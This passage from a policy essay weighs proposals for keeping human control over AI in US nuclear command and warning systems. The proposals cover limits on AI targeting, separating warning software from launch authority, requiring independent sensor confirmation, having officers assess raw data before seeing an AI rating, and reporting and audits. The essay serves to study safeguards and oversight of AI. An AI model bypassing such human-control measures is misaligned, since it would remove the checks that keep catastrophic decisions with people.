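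Depp and Scharre also want the Pentagon to rule out nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles that can return, such as drone bombers. Launching a missile is a decision to strike, but a president could send a drone bomber on patrol just as a signal, and the military might lose contact with it. In 2017 a small Army drone flew more than 600 miles from southern Arizona to Denver after its operators lost contact with it. The Senate ban would require a human decision before such an aircraft used a nuclear weapon, but would not stop the aircraft from carrying one.

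### Should a ban cover targeting or warning?

Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, wants to keep AI-assisted software from selecting targets for nuclear war plans or proposing new ones during a nuclear conflict. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) worries that algorithms will give hurried commanders lists of options that leave out "creative, human-centered solutions". For example, the best response to a doubtful warning might be to telephone the adversary, but a program that ranks strike plans would never include that option.

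This proposal would affect the scenario, but how much depends on the definition of targeting. If human planners had chosen all the targets in advance and the program only ranked their plans, it might still comply. A ban that also covered ranking would prevent this, but it would also prohibit software that could warn the president that one option would kill far more civilians than another. Lawmakers could instead let a program estimate the consequences of each option but forbid it to recommend one. Someone would still have to decide which consequences to show first, but the president would see the estimates without a recommendation from the program.

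A ban on AI in warning is harder to defend because it would remove the software that identifies fires and faulty sensors, and officials would have to decide whether decades-old automated systems counted as AI. Kimball instead proposes keeping AI for warning and launch systems physically disconnected from launch authority. This would be one of several "firebreaks" to stop an automated process from leading to nuclear use without human approval.

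Physical separation would effectively protect against a software fault that triggered a launch directly. It would not have stopped the strike in the scenario, because the program had no cable connection to the missiles and people passed on the false warning.

### Turning human control into requirements

Another approach is to specify what people must do, and what a system must show, before its output reaches the president. *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), an article in the Arms Control Association's journal, argues that countries need cooperative agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), Shanahan says the most serious risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes "what commanders believe to be true", which is a good reason for safeguards to cover information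 as well as launch authority.

**Independent confirmation.** Warning centres already look for agreement between two kinds of sensor. Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should also look for agreement between two AI systems with different algorithms and training data. In the scenario, a second program might have recognised the fire. But two teams working from the same scarce launch data could build programs that make the same mistakes, so agreement between programs should not replace agreement between a satellite and a radar.

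People also need to be independent of each other. If each of two officers wrongly followed the machine 8.3% of the time, like the cadets, and their errors were unrelated, both would do so only about 0.7% of the time. But the errors of two officers looking at the same "87%" would not be unrelated. The experiment suggests having at least one officer record an assessment of the original sensor data before seeing the program's rating. This would take time and practice, but it would give inspectors a way to check that there was a "human in the loop".

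A law could hardly guarantee the president a minimum of 20 minutes to decide when a missile from a nearby submarine might arrive in 15. A more practical rule would bar officials from recommending retaliation based on an AI assessment until another kind of sensor has confirmed the attack. In the scenario, they would have waited about ten minutes for the radars, which would have detected nothing.

The main objection to waiting is that a real attack could destroy land-based missiles before they launched. But in the 2022 posture review, the Pentagon said its forces could absorb a first strike, so the president should be able to wait. Kimball would go further and have nuclear-armed states move away from plans that call for prompt retaliation. That would reduce the pressure behind all three gaps, but it is a much larger change than a rule about software, and the nuclear powers have shown little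 interest in it.

**Testing thresholds.** Saltini and Pan argue in War on the Rocks that preventing AI from taking control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the risk of an unintended launch, and they propose a numerical ceiling on the probability of an accidental one. The ceiling would apply to the whole system, including its people, so adding a human operator wouldn't be enough to meet it. Proving that a system meets the ceiling would be difficult. Confirming even a modest false-alarm rate could take decades, so any estimate would depend heavily on simulations and expert judgment. The ceiling would still be useful because engineers would have to write down their assumptions, which others could then challenge.

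Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits of their practices. For warning software, the reports should include false alarms that officers caught and cases where they overruled a correct result. These would show whether people were trusting the system too much or too little. The Pentagon would have good reason to classify the reports, since an enemy could learn from them how to fool the sensors, but Congress and a small group of independent reviewers could still read them.

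Reporting is probably the best place to start, because it requires no agreement on the meaning of "critical", doesn't slow a decision in a crisis, and would provide evidence for setting the other requirements. Recording an independent human assessment would be the next most useful step, because it directly addresses over-reliance. Officers who run the systems would need to help write both rules. Researchers and practitioners already have some contact. *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026) describes how researchers from the Institute for Security and Technology discussed early findings on AI in NC3 with practitioners at STRATCOM's symposium that summer.

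The United States could adopt all of this by itself, but it would benefit if other countries did the same, since a false alarm in Moscow or Beijing could be just as deadly. The prospects for a treaty are poor. The last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026, and that year's conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless suggests there may be more room for agreement on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear or AI questions. Governments would find it hard to inspect one another's warning software, but they could tell one another about their procedures, including whether an officer must assess the sensor data before seeing a machine's conclusion.
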